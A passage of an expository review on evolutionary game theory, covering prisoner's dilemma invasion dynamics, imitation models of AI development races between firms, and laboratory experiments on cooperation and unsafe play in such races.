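Tit-for-tat passes this test against constant defection. In the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and δ = 0.9), a lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 14, while they earn 30 with each other. Tit-for-tat fails the test against Always cooperate because both strategies earn 30 whichever of the two they meet. Always cooperate is therefore a neutral mutant, which selection neither removes nor favours, so its share rises and falls by chance, a process biologists call drift.

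Drift matters because it can let defectors in. If a share x of the population always cooperates and the rest use tit-for-tat, a rare defector earns more than the cooperators when

50x + 14(1 − x) > 30, or x > 4/9.

*Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) calls the first step, in which Always cooperate spreads by drift, "neutral invasion".

Selten and Hammerstein proved in 1984 that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable. For example, if a strategy never randomises, two players who both use it produce a single sequence of moves, so most possible histories never occur. A newcomer who would act differently only after one of those histories earns exactly what the residents earn.

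Boyd and Lorberbaum showed in 1987 that a strategy can also lose ground when several kinds of mutant are present at once. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) summarises their result as showing that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable under those conditions. Suppose a few players using suspicious tit-for-tat and a few using tit-for-two-tats appear in a population of tit-for-tat players. Against suspicious tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats ignores the opening defection and earns 27, while tit-for-tat retaliates and earns 23.7. The two strategies earn the same against everyone else present, so selection favours tit-for-two-tats.

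García and van Veelen add that when the game is long enough, a population can leave every equilibrium in two steps. A neutral mutant spreads by drift, and then a third strategy that could not have invaded alone can do so. Populations can leave defection this way as well as cooperation. Suspicious tit-for-tat is a neutral mutant among constant defectors, since everyone defects and earns 10. But it cooperates after its partner does, so once its share passes about 7%, a rare tit-for-tat player earns more than 10.

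According to García and van Veelen, more sophisticated strategies do not prevent these changes, though short simulations can miss them. Axelrod's simulations of evolving strategies ran for 50 to 150 generations, and some later ones were too short to show whether cooperation would collapse. Lindgren ran his for up to 90,000 generations and found repeated cycles.

### From defection to cooperation and back

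In *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied a finite population with three strategies. The population cycled from Always defect to tit-for-tat, then to Always cooperate, and back to Always defect. It did so even though Always defect was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that any single player who switched away from it would earn less.

García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that Imhof and colleagues' model lowers tit-for-tat's payoff to account for its greater complexity. Always cooperate therefore earns slightly more than tit-for-tat among cooperators and spreads by selection rather than drift, so tit-for-tat is not even a weak equilibrium in that model.

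Tit-for-tat needs some luck to replace constant defection. In a population of 100 with the running payoffs, it earns less than constant defection until eight players use it, and more after that. In an example with occasional mistakes, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of 100 defectors with probability 0.013, compared with 0.01 for a neutral mutant. Mistakes set off long runs of retaliation between tit-for-tat players, so Always cooperate then invades easily, and defectors soon follow.

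How long the population spends at each stage depends partly on which mutations can occur. In their 2012 simulations with all eight deterministic reactive strategies, García and Traulsen first let any strategy mutate into any other. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy over a wide range of selection strengths, and constant defection overtook it only when selection was very strong. They then let each mutation change only one part of a strategy: the first move, the response to cooperation or the response to defection. Under this rule, constant defection overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower selection strength. A defector needs two such changes to become a tit-for-tat player, so a single mutation could no longer turn one into the other.

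Mutation can also protect cooperation. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) finds that cooperation is generally stable in its model, and that mutations make cooperative equilibria more robust against neutral invasions. Mutation could do this by steadily introducing a few constant defectors, which give tit-for-tat an advantage over Always cooperate. In the running example, tit-for-tat earns 9 against a constant defector and Always cooperate earns 0. Suspicious mutants give Always cooperate the advantage instead, but it is smaller, at 3.3 points.

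### How imitation works in a finite population

The race models use a particular imitation process. Each player's earnings are an average over games with everyone else in a population of Z players. At each step, one randomly chosen player, Ben, compares his earnings f_B with the earnings f_A of another, Ann. He adopts her strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B))).

This is the Fermi rule, named after a formula in physics. The selection strength β determines how much a difference in earnings matters.

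| Selection strength β | Chance of copying a player who earns 1 point more | 10 points more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | Over 99.9% |

Ben may also copy someone who earns less. At β = 0.1, he copies a player who earns 10 points less about 27% of the time. Weak selection can therefore let a new strategy spread even while it earns less than the old one.

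Suppose players use only two strategies, A and B. The number of A players changes by at most one at each step, and an increase is e^(β(f_A − f_B)) times as likely as a decrease. Eventually everyone uses the same strategy, which biologists call fixation. In a population of Z players, a single neutral mutant reaches fixation with probability 1/Z, because each player's strategy is equally likely to be the one that survives.

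After fixation, nothing changes until there is another mutation. If mutations are rare, the population spends nearly all its time with everyone using one strategy, and the fixation probabilities determine how often it moves between strategies. The stationary distribution is the share of time it spends at each strategy in the long run.

With two strategies and equal mutation rates in both directions, the ratio of time spent at A to time spent at B is the ratio of their fixation probabilities. Let a and b be A's payoffs against A and B, and let c and d be B's payoffs against A and B. Multiplying the odds of an increase over all the steps from one A player to Z − 1 gives approximately

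e^(βZ(a + b − c − d)/2)

in a large population. A is therefore more common in the long run if a + b > c + d, which is the condition for risk dominance. The sums matter because an invading strategy must do well at every stage, from being rare to being almost universal.

The exponent also explains why simulations often shift abruptly from one prevailing strategy to another when payoffs change slightly. With Z = 100 and β = 2, raising a + b by one point multiplies the ratio by roughly e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. García and Traulsen showed in 2012 that unequal mutation rates can offset a payoff advantage, but the stronger selection is, the more unequal the rates must be.

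### A short race for a large prize

*To regulate or not* applies this process to Always Safe (AS), Always Unsafe (AU) and Conditionally Safe (CS). Players race to complete a fixed number of steps, and unsafe play is s times as fast as safe play. If the prize is much larger than the payoffs from the rounds, the players' average earnings over time depend almost entirely on who wins and how soon. The table gives these earnings as multiples of what a safe player would earn by winning every race alone, where p is the risk that a player loses everything after constant unsafe play.

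| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **AU** | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 | s(1 − p) |
| **CS** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Two safe players do better than two unsafe players if

1/2 > s(1 − p)/2, or p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe play risk-dominates unsafe play if p > 1 − 1/(3s), as calculated earlier. At s = 1.5, this boundary is 0.78 and the other is 0.33.

Between the boundaries, imitation leaves everyone worse off. At p = 0.6, two safe players get 0.5 each, while two unsafe players get only 0.3. But an unsafe player gets 0.6 against a safe one, who gets nothing, so players who compare earnings copy the unsafe player. The game is a prisoner's dilemma up to p = 0.67 and a Stag Hunt from there to 0.78. In the Stag Hunt, a safe population can resist a lone unsafe player but is easier to displace than an unsafe population.

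*To regulate or not* calls this range the dilemma zone and argues that regulation to promote safety is useful only there. Above 0.78, players adopt safe play without regulation. Below 0.33, unsafe play spreads and earns the players more than safe play would. The argument covers only the players' own welfare, because the basic model does not include harm to anyone else.

Adding CS leaves the boundaries unchanged because its row is identical to that of AS. CS retaliates against AU from the second round, but by then it has fallen behind and gets none of the prize. Retaliating gains it only round payoffs, which are negligible here. For example, in a race of 100 steps with a prize of 10,000 points and no chance of detection, AS risk-dominates AU when p is above 0.775, and CS does so when p is above 0.769.

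In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) likewise report that adding a strategy like CS does not change the dynamics or make play safer. They contrast this with ordinary repeated dilemmas, where reciprocity promotes cooperation, and leave CS out of their main analysis.

Another strategy is to always play safe but pay to slow down an opponent who has played unsafe. If this brings both players to a standstill, the unsafe player no longer wins the prize. With a large enough prize, the punishing strategy then risk-dominates AU whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, which covers the whole dilemma zone. So a conditional response can work in a short race if it stops the opponent from winning, but copying the opponent's unsafe moves comes too late to do that.

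These boundaries assume that any player may meet and copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated AS and AU on networks where players interact only with their neighbours. The results barely changed on a square grid. On networks where a few players have many more connections than the rest, unsafe play became less common in almost all the conditions tested.

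### Long races, where retaliation counts

In a very long race, round payoffs outweigh the prize, so CS and AS no longer earn the same against AU. With the payoffs used so far and no detection, an AS player gets 0.6 points a round against AU, while a CS player gets close to 2 and again faces no risk because it loses the race.

The next table gives the lowest p at which each condition holds in a very long race with s = 1.5. It also accounts for the chance that others discover unsafe play, in which case the unsafe player earns nothing that round.

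| Chance of detection per round | AS risk-dominates AU | CS risk-dominates AU | Two safe players earn more than two unsafe players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Any p | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Without detection, CS lowers the risk needed for safe play to prevail from 0.64 to 0.25. With frequent detection, AS does better than CS because it avoids the risk CS takes of losing its earnings each time it retaliates, and it takes the whole market when its opponent is caught. With these payoffs, AS overtakes CS when the chance of detection reaches about 38%.

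Retaliation can also favour more caution than is good for the players. Without detection, CS risk-dominates AU at any p above 0.25, but two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones until p reaches 0.5. *To regulate or not* therefore concludes that promoting risk-taking in the long race would raise the players' welfare when p is between these two values.

### Adding a strategy that opens with an unsafe move

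Fernández Domingos and Han add Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS) to these three strategies. They use a population of 100, a selection strength of 2 and a mutation rate of 1/100. AU is the most common strategy when the maximum private risk p is below about 0.2, CAS when it is between about 0.2 and 0.6, and CS when it is above about 0.6.

The first change makes little difference to what players do, because two CAS players play unsafe in every round, just as two AU players do. Unsafe moves therefore remain very common until CS takes over, when their frequency drops sharply to almost zero.

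Comparing the 2020 and 2026 results doesn't isolate the effect of adding CAS, because the 2026 model also differs from the earlier ones in other ways. The 2026 race has a prize of 100 points and lasts nine rounds on average, so a player who finishes second can still earn an appreciable amount. This makes CS matter even without CAS. If AU faces only one safe strategy, AS risk-dominates AU above p = 0.660, and CS does so above p = 0.594. The effect of adding CAS can be calculated directly from the payoffs of the 2026 game.

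AU and CAS earn the same against each other and against themselves, so each is a neutral mutant of the other. Any advantage must come from meeting the few AS and CS players that mutation supplies. CAS starts to earn more than AU at a lower risk against AS than against CS. If AS and CS mutants are equally common, CAS has the higher average when

(110.4 − 14.4p) + (91.8 − 50.2p) > 121.6(1 − p) + 118.4(1 − p),

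or p above about 0.216. This is close to the simulated change at 0.2. Equilibrium analysis does not reveal such a change, because it treats AU and CAS as equally good replies to each other up to p = 0.610.

The second change depends on CAS as an intermediate step. At p = 0.7, players in an AU population earn 20.4 and a lone CS player earns 16.6. Without CAS, CS would have to spread to about 14% of the population while earning less than AU before it earned more. CAS can replace AU without earning less than it, and a CS player earns 25.2 against CAS. Once CAS makes up about 44% of an otherwise AU population, a single CS player earns more than the residents.

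This is an indirect invasion of the kind García and van Veelen describe. Always cooperate allows defectors to invade a tit-for-tat population in the prisoner's dilemma, just as a strategy that starts with an unsafe move allows a cautious strategy to invade an unsafe population in the race.

| Exact threshold for p | What changes there | Change in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.216 | CAS earns more than AU against equal numbers of AS and CS | AU gives way to CAS at about 0.2 |
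| 0.610 | CAS–CAS stops being an equilibrium | CAS gives way to CS at about 0.6 |
| 0.652 | CS–CS becomes an equilibrium | None reported |
| 0.756 | AU–AU stops being an equilibrium | None reported |

Between 0.610 and 0.652, CS and CAS are best replies to each other, so selection favours a mixture of the two. Above 0.652, CS does better than CAS against both CS and CAS. AU–AU remains an equilibrium until 0.756, but the population drifts away from it towards CAS. CS therefore prevails well before CS–CS becomes the only equilibrium pair.

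Drift can also increase the share of AS in a CS population, where AS is a neutral mutant. At p = 0.7, CAS earns more than CS once AS exceeds about 5% of the population, compared with 24% at p = 0.9. But AS players earn only 8.6 against CAS, so they disappear as CAS spreads. CS then earns more than CAS again and recovers. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors who invade this way can persist longer, because constant defection is an equilibrium.

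These results depend on fairly strong selection and fairly rare mutation. Fernández Domingos and Han find a stable pattern when the strength of selection, β, is above 1, over a wide range of mutation rates. When mutation is frequent enough, the four strategies become almost equally common at every level of risk.

The model also limits players to the four strategies. At p = 0.9, the Late Unsafe strategy described earlier earns 5.5 points more against CS than CS players earn against each other. With β = 2, a CS player who saw that difference would almost certainly copy Late Unsafe. If mutation could produce Late Unsafe, it would spread through the CS population until everyone used it and earned only 35.5.

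## How people play

Experiments can test whether people use conditional strategies and whether their choices change with the payoffs as the theory predicts. Economists have studied both questions in the repeated prisoner's dilemma since the 1970s. Fernández Domingos and Han later tested the race game with paid participants. The participants responded to their opponents' moves, but raising the maximum private risk from 0.6 to 0.9 had no detectable effect on their choices.

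### The chance of another round

Experimenters create a continuation probability δ in the laboratory by letting chance decide after each round whether the game goes on. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. Their participants played one repeated game at each δ, against a programmed opponent. In the first round, 19% cooperated when δ was 0.105 and 36% when it was 0.895. In their 1983 study, cooperation was highest at the middle value of δ. In 1995, Roth still described the evidence as equivocal.

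Later experimenters had each participant play many repeated games, usually with a new partner each time, and found much larger effects. Dal Bó reported results close to the theoretical predictions in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). Cooperation was about four times as common with a δ of 0.75 as in games played only once. It was also more common than in games with the same expected length but a known last round.

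Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey published in its final form in 2018, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants in fifteen studies. To compare games with different payoffs, they rescaled each one so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Two numbers then describe any prisoner's dilemma:

g = (T − R)/(R − P) and ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P).

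The number g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector, each divided by R − P. In the running example (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), g is 1 and ℓ is 0.5. The next table gives estimates of first-round cooperation when g and ℓ are both 0.5, as in Roth and Murnighan's game.

| Repeated games played, including this one | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
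|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

People hardly respond to δ in their first game, where raising it from 0.105 to 0.895 increases cooperation by 13 percentage points. By their fifteenth game, the same change increases cooperation by 61 points. Roth and Murnighan's participants played only one game at each δ, which probably explains why they responded so little to it.

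Participants seem to learn from the games they play. They are 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their last partner did, even though they will probably face someone else. If the previous game lasted fifteen rounds instead of five, they are another 6 points more likely to cooperate at the start. Most participants in Dal Bó's experiment already had a good idea of how long games would last. Their average guesses were 1.96 rounds at δ = 0.5 and 3.81 at δ = 0.75, close to the correct answers of 2 and 4. People may therefore learn from a long game how much cooperation is worth, rather than how long to expect the next game to be.

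### When cooperation is worth the risk

Two Grim players are in equilibrium if δ is at least g/(1 + g), which is the earlier condition written in the rescaled payoffs. By their seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round where this condition held, and 14% where it did not. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience when it could not be an equilibrium, and concluded that it survives experience only when it can be.

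Cooperation often fails even where it can be an equilibrium. In one treatment δ was 0.75, g was 1 and ℓ was 8. Almost nobody cooperated, although Grim is an equilibrium there once δ reaches 0.5. That threshold does not depend on ℓ, because it assumes each player is certain that the other uses Grim and so will not exploit them. Without that certainty, a player who cooperated in the first round of this treatment risked a loss eight times the gain from a round of mutual cooperation.

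Risk dominance takes this uncertainty into account. Against an opponent who is equally likely to use Grim or Always defect, Grim earns at least as much as Always defect if

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

The threshold is 0.6 in the running example and 0.9 in the treatment where almost nobody cooperated. By the seventh game, 56% of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation was risk-dominant, compared with 16% when it wasn't. But risk dominance doesn't guarantee cooperation. In two treatments where cooperation was risk-dominant and δ was 0.875, 86% cooperated when g and ℓ were both 1/3, but only about a third did when g was 0.5 and ℓ was 3.5.

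Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore also measure how confident a player must be that the other will use Grim before cooperating is worthwhile. At the threshold for risk dominance, the required probability is one half. Cooperation was common only where players needed little confidence in each other. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) found that participants generally predicted the other player's choices accurately, although they were somewhat too pessimistic early in games without a known end.

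These results are also relevant to a cost of defection, because a fixed cost k lowers both g and ℓ. In the running example, setting k to 0.5 reduces g from 1 to 0.6 and ℓ from 0.5 to 0.2. Dal Bó and Fréchette's regression for the fifteenth game then predicts more cooperation at either value of δ.

| | No cost | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
| δ = 0.9 | 75% | 83% |

These predictions come from games with different payoffs, not from an experiment that fined defectors. They also apply only while the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, so they don't cover costs high enough to turn it into Chicken. Within those limits, the data support the prediction that a modest cost of defection makes cooperation more common.

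### Which strategies people choose

If two players cooperate in every round, each could be using tit-for-tat, Grim or Always cooperate, so cooperation rates alone do not reveal their strategies. Researchers can instead elicit strategies by asking participants to specify a complete plan. But the request may change how people play, and some may be unable to express what they do as a rule for play.

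The other approach is to infer strategies from the moves. Dal Bó and Fréchette's method starts with a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each participant follows one of them, with occasional mistakes. It then finds the share of participants using each strategy, and the error rate, that make the observed moves most likely. Data from several games help distinguish strategies that often produce the same moves. For example, someone who cooperated throughout most games, but in one defected permanently after a partner's defection, is more likely to be using Grim than Always cooperate. If the list omits a popular strategy, most of its share goes to the listed strategy that resembles it most.

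Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, elicited participants' strategies and also recorded their choices round by round. Most participants chose Always defect, tit-for-tat or Grim, and the strategies inferred statistically from their moves matched the ones they chose fairly well. The next table gives elicited shares from an early version of this study, in which the remaining participants chose other strategies.

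| δ | g | ℓ | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 53% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 47% | 10% | 10% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 14% | 39% | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 22% | 25% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 25% | 19% | 36% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 12% | 30% | 35% | 0% | 8% |

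The share of people who always defect depends on both δ and the payoffs. With the larger g and ℓ, it falls from 53% to 14% as δ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. At δ = 0.75, it is 47% with the larger values and 12% with the smaller ones. The row for δ = 0.95 is less reliable than the others because it comes from only 36 participants.

The equilibrium conditions for the two kinds of tit-for-tat fit these shares reasonably well. With the larger g and ℓ, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium only if δ is at least about 0.90, and tit-for-tat's share rises from 10% at δ = 0.75 to 39% at δ = 0.9. Two suspicious tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium only if δ is at most about 0.52. Suspicious tit-for-tat is most common at δ = 0.5, although it is almost as common at 0.75 and still has a 7% share at 0.9. With the smaller g and ℓ, the upper limit on δ for suspicious tit-for-tat is 0.36, below both values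 tested, and hardly anyone chooses it.

Conditional defection is thus a minority choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Its share ranges from 0% to 14% across the seventeen treatments that Dal Bó and Fréchette list, including those where researchers inferred strategies from moves. The inferred shares show no clear relation to the equilibrium condition, which is partly to be expected because suspicious tit-for-tat and Always defect produce the same moves against anyone who never cooperates. At δ = 0.5 with the larger g and ℓ, the shares inferred in an earlier experiment were 91% for Always defect and 2% for suspicious tit-for-tat, while the elicited shares were 53% and 14%.

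Always defect, tit-for-tat and Grim together account for most participants in fifteen of the seventeen treatments. Win-stay, lose-shift is never common, despite its success in simulations. Always cooperate accounts for at most 8% of participants in all but one treatment, where it reaches 24%. In evolutionary models, it spreads by drift once most players use tit-for-tat, but an experimental session gives players at most a few dozen games in which this could happen.

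Yves Breitmoser argued in 2015 that most experienced players randomise after the first round instead of following a fixed rule. Dal Bó and Fréchette replied that five fixed strategies (the three common ones, Always cooperate and suspicious tit-for-tat) exactly match 79% of play in games longer than two rounds, once participants had played at least four games. But many of these games were short, which makes an exact match easier. Glynatsi and colleagues note that people often consider more than the last round, especially in games where players sometimes defect by mistake.

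### The race experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han ran their experiment online between June 2024 and July 2025. Participants took the roles of rival companies seeking "technological supremacy". Each played a single race against another participant, with a maximum private risk p of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. After every round, they saw both players' moves, points, progress and accumulated risk.

Players received a fixed £2 plus £2 for every hundred points. At p = 0.9, two players who always played safe could expect to earn about £1.18 each from the race, compared with about £0.14 each if both always played unsafe.

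Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test before the race began. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, starting with round two because it uses each player's previous move as a predictor. The next table compares the average share of unsafe moves with the share in equilibrium among the race's four strategies.

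| Maximum private risk p | Participants | Unsafe moves from round two | Unsafe moves in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | 64.0% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 105 | 55.8% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 136 | 56.4% | 0% |

Players behaved almost the same at p = 0.6 and p = 0.9, although the theory predicts that they would use Always Unsafe (AU) or Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS) at p = 0.6 and Conditionally Safe (CS) at p = 0.9.

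Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered the hypothesis that people would play safe more often at a risk of 0.9 than at 0.6. They found no significant difference. If each participant counts as an independent observation, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in unsafe play of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 7. This range allows for a small effect of risk, but not for anything like the predicted switch.

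A slight inaccuracy in the model would not explain these results either. CAS–CAS stops being an equilibrium at a risk of 0.610, so a small error could mean that CS should already prevail at 0.6. But unsafe play should then have been rare at both levels of risk, and participants chose it more than half the time at each.

### The low-risk group

Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with p = 0.1 after seeing the first results. Many participants had opened with an unsafe move and then responded to their opponents, so the researchers revised their model, which then predicted clearer differences at lower risk. The new group did play unsafe about 8 percentage points more often than the other two. Both differences were just significant at the 5% level in tests that compared participants' averages and corrected for making three comparisons.

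The result supports the revised model, because the prediction came before the data. But the groups took part at different times and differed in more than their level of risk. South Africans made up 69% of the low-risk group, 23% of the group at 0.6 and 43% of the group at 0.9. The comparisons also treat the two players in a race as independent, although they influence each other.

In regressions that allow for pairing and control for nationality, age, sex and risk preferences, the low-risk group doesn't differ significantly from either of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that, after round one, earlier moves and race position explain more of the variation than risk does. That doesn't explain why the effect of risk is so uncertain, because the differences are insignificant even in a regression without those two variables.

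A figure caption in their paper wrongly describes unsafe play as higher at 0.6 and 0.9 than at 0.1. Their tables show the opposite, and the signs of the test statistics in the caption agree with the tables, so the wording is probably a slip.

### What predicted an unsafe move

The data supported neither registered hypothesis, so Fernández Domingos and Han searched the same data for other explanations. These exploratory analyses are weaker evidence than tests of hypotheses stated in advance, because a search through many possible patterns is likely to find some by chance.

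The next table gives estimates from the fullest main regression and the preregistered one, with standard errors in brackets. Positive numbers mean unsafe play was more likely. The first three rows assume that, apart from the change each row describes, the players are roughly level or both previous moves were safe.

| Predictor of an unsafe move | Main regression | Registered regression |
|---|---|---|
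| Opponent's last move was unsafe | 0.607 (0.192) | 0.282 (0.148) |
| Player's own last move was unsafe | −0.193 (0.192) | −0.620 (0.147) |
| Each step ahead in the race | −0.296 (0.149) | −0.286 (0.155) |
| Player's first move was unsafe | 0.217 (0.116) | Not included |
| Choice of a riskier gamble | −0.023 (0.031) | −0.045 (0.031) |

The estimates are in log-odds, so 0.607 means that an unsafe move by the opponent multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by e^0.607, or about 1.8. For a player who would otherwise play unsafe half the time, this raises the probability to 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 73%. If the player's own last move was also unsafe, the estimated effect of the opponent's move rises to about 1.0 in log-odds.

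This is evidence of conditional play, but the response is much weaker than that of CS and CAS players, who copy every move. The average response could come from a minority who copy their opponents exactly, from many who copy them loosely, or from a mix of both. Fernández Domingos and Han do not sort participants by strategy, which Dal Bó and Fréchette's method would do.

Dal Bó and Fréchette warn against inferring strategies by regressing each move on the previous round. Such a regression misses responses to rounds before that and doesn't fully account for how a partner's last move depends on the player's own earlier moves. If Ann plays unsafe in round three, Ben copies her in round four and Ann plays unsafe again in round five, she may be responding to Ben or continuing to play unsafe regardless of his move. Fernández Domingos and Han accept that their estimates describe associations, not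 causes.

The predictors also rank differently in the registered regression. The player's own last move has the largest estimate, which is negative, so people tended to switch to safe play after an unsafe move. The opponent's last move has less than half the effect it has in the main regression and narrowly misses statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han say both regressions show that the player's own last move is the most robust predictor, but this contradicts their main analysis.

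This may be partly because the registered regression gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, while the main one doesn't. If some pairs play unsafe often for reasons other than reacting to each other, the main regression would make players look more responsive to each other than they are.

#### Being ahead or behind

Fernández Domingos and Han emphasise fear of falling behind, including in their title. When both players have just played safe, each step a player is ahead lowers the log-odds that they make an unsafe move by 0.296. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the regression omits the player's first move.

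Combining the estimates in the main regression shows that the relation depends on what the players have just done.

| Player's last move | Opponent's last move | Effect of each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.30 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.17 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.21 |

After playing unsafe themselves, players who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again. This situation was common because more than half of all moves were unsafe. In a simpler regression with a single effect for race position, the estimate is slightly positive but not significant (0.065, standard error 0.067).

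Leading may make players somewhat more cautious even if these numbers don't show it. People who like unsafe moves usually get ahead by making them, so leaders would still play unsafe more often as a group. Fernández Domingos and Han also report that participants who were behind chose unsafe moves more often than those who were ahead. The evidence is therefore mixed and doesn't establish that falling behind causes unsafe play in general.

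They conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure as well as individual risk. But every participant competed against one rival for the same prize, so the experiment did not compare stronger and weaker competition.

#### First moves and attitudes to risk

A player who opened with an unsafe move was somewhat more likely to play unsafe later. The estimated effect of 0.217 would raise a 50% probability of playing unsafe to about 55%, but its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The estimate is 0.291 and significant when the regression leaves out the other player's moves and race position. These results weakly support including CAS in the model.

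Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles as a measure of their attitudes to risk. The safest paid 28 points for certain, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70 with equal probability. People who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe. The estimated effects are slightly negative, but none is statistically significant. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, attitudes to risk are also weak predictors of strategy in repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments.

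Together, the predictors explain little of the variation in play. The fullest regression scores 0.04 on a common measure of fit, where values of 0.2 to 0.4 are considered excellent. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that low scores are normal for individual yes-or-no choices, but a score this low is also compatible with many kinds of behaviour besides the four strategies.

### Fitting the evolutionary model

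The evolutionary model predicts a sharp switch to safe play when selection is strong. To match the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han fixed the mutation rate at 5% and varied the selection strength β. The best fit was β = 0.01, far below their reference value of 2 and so weak that copying is almost random.

Weak selection and frequent mutation keep all four strategies in use, and this alone brings the model closer to the data. If a quarter of the population uses each strategy, whatever the risk, exactly half of all moves are unsafe, because swapping safe and unsafe exchanges Always Safe (AS) with AU and CS with CAS, which leaves the mix of strategies unchanged. Participants' averages of 64.0%, 55.8% and 56.4% are all closer to 50% than to the equilibrium predictions of 100% and 0%.

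The payoffs still matter somewhat in the fitted model, and at p = 0.9 they move its prediction away from the participants' average. In an equal mix of the four strategies, AU earns about 9 points and the other three earn between 33 and 39. Selection therefore mainly reduces AU's share, which should bring unsafe play below 50%, but participants averaged 56.4%.

Fernández Domingos and Han compare the model with the median participant in each group and claim only that it reproduces the general pattern. This is a modest test, because they had only three medians to match and chose β after seeing them. The fit shows that a population using these strategies with a lot of randomness can behave roughly as participants did, but not that participants used them or that rising risk moved anyone from CAS to CS.

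### One race may be too few

Behaviour may not have changed with the risk partly because each participant ran only one race. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, people respond weakly to the conditions of a repeated game the first time they play it. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, the difference in cooperation between games where it could be an equilibrium and games where it couldn't was 17 points in the first game people played and 35 in the seventh. The race is also harder to work out than a prisoner's dilemma, because the cost of an unsafe move depends on who wins and on how often the winner played unsafe.

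The evolutionary model describes a population that has had a long time to compare earnings and copy successful players, so a single race does not test it closely. A better test would have people run many races against changing opponents. If the theory is right, unsafe play should then become rare at p = 0.9 and remain common at p = 0.1.

With experience, participants might learn conditional caution, or they might learn to exploit it by saving their unsafe moves for rounds that could end the race. Repeated races would show which they learn.
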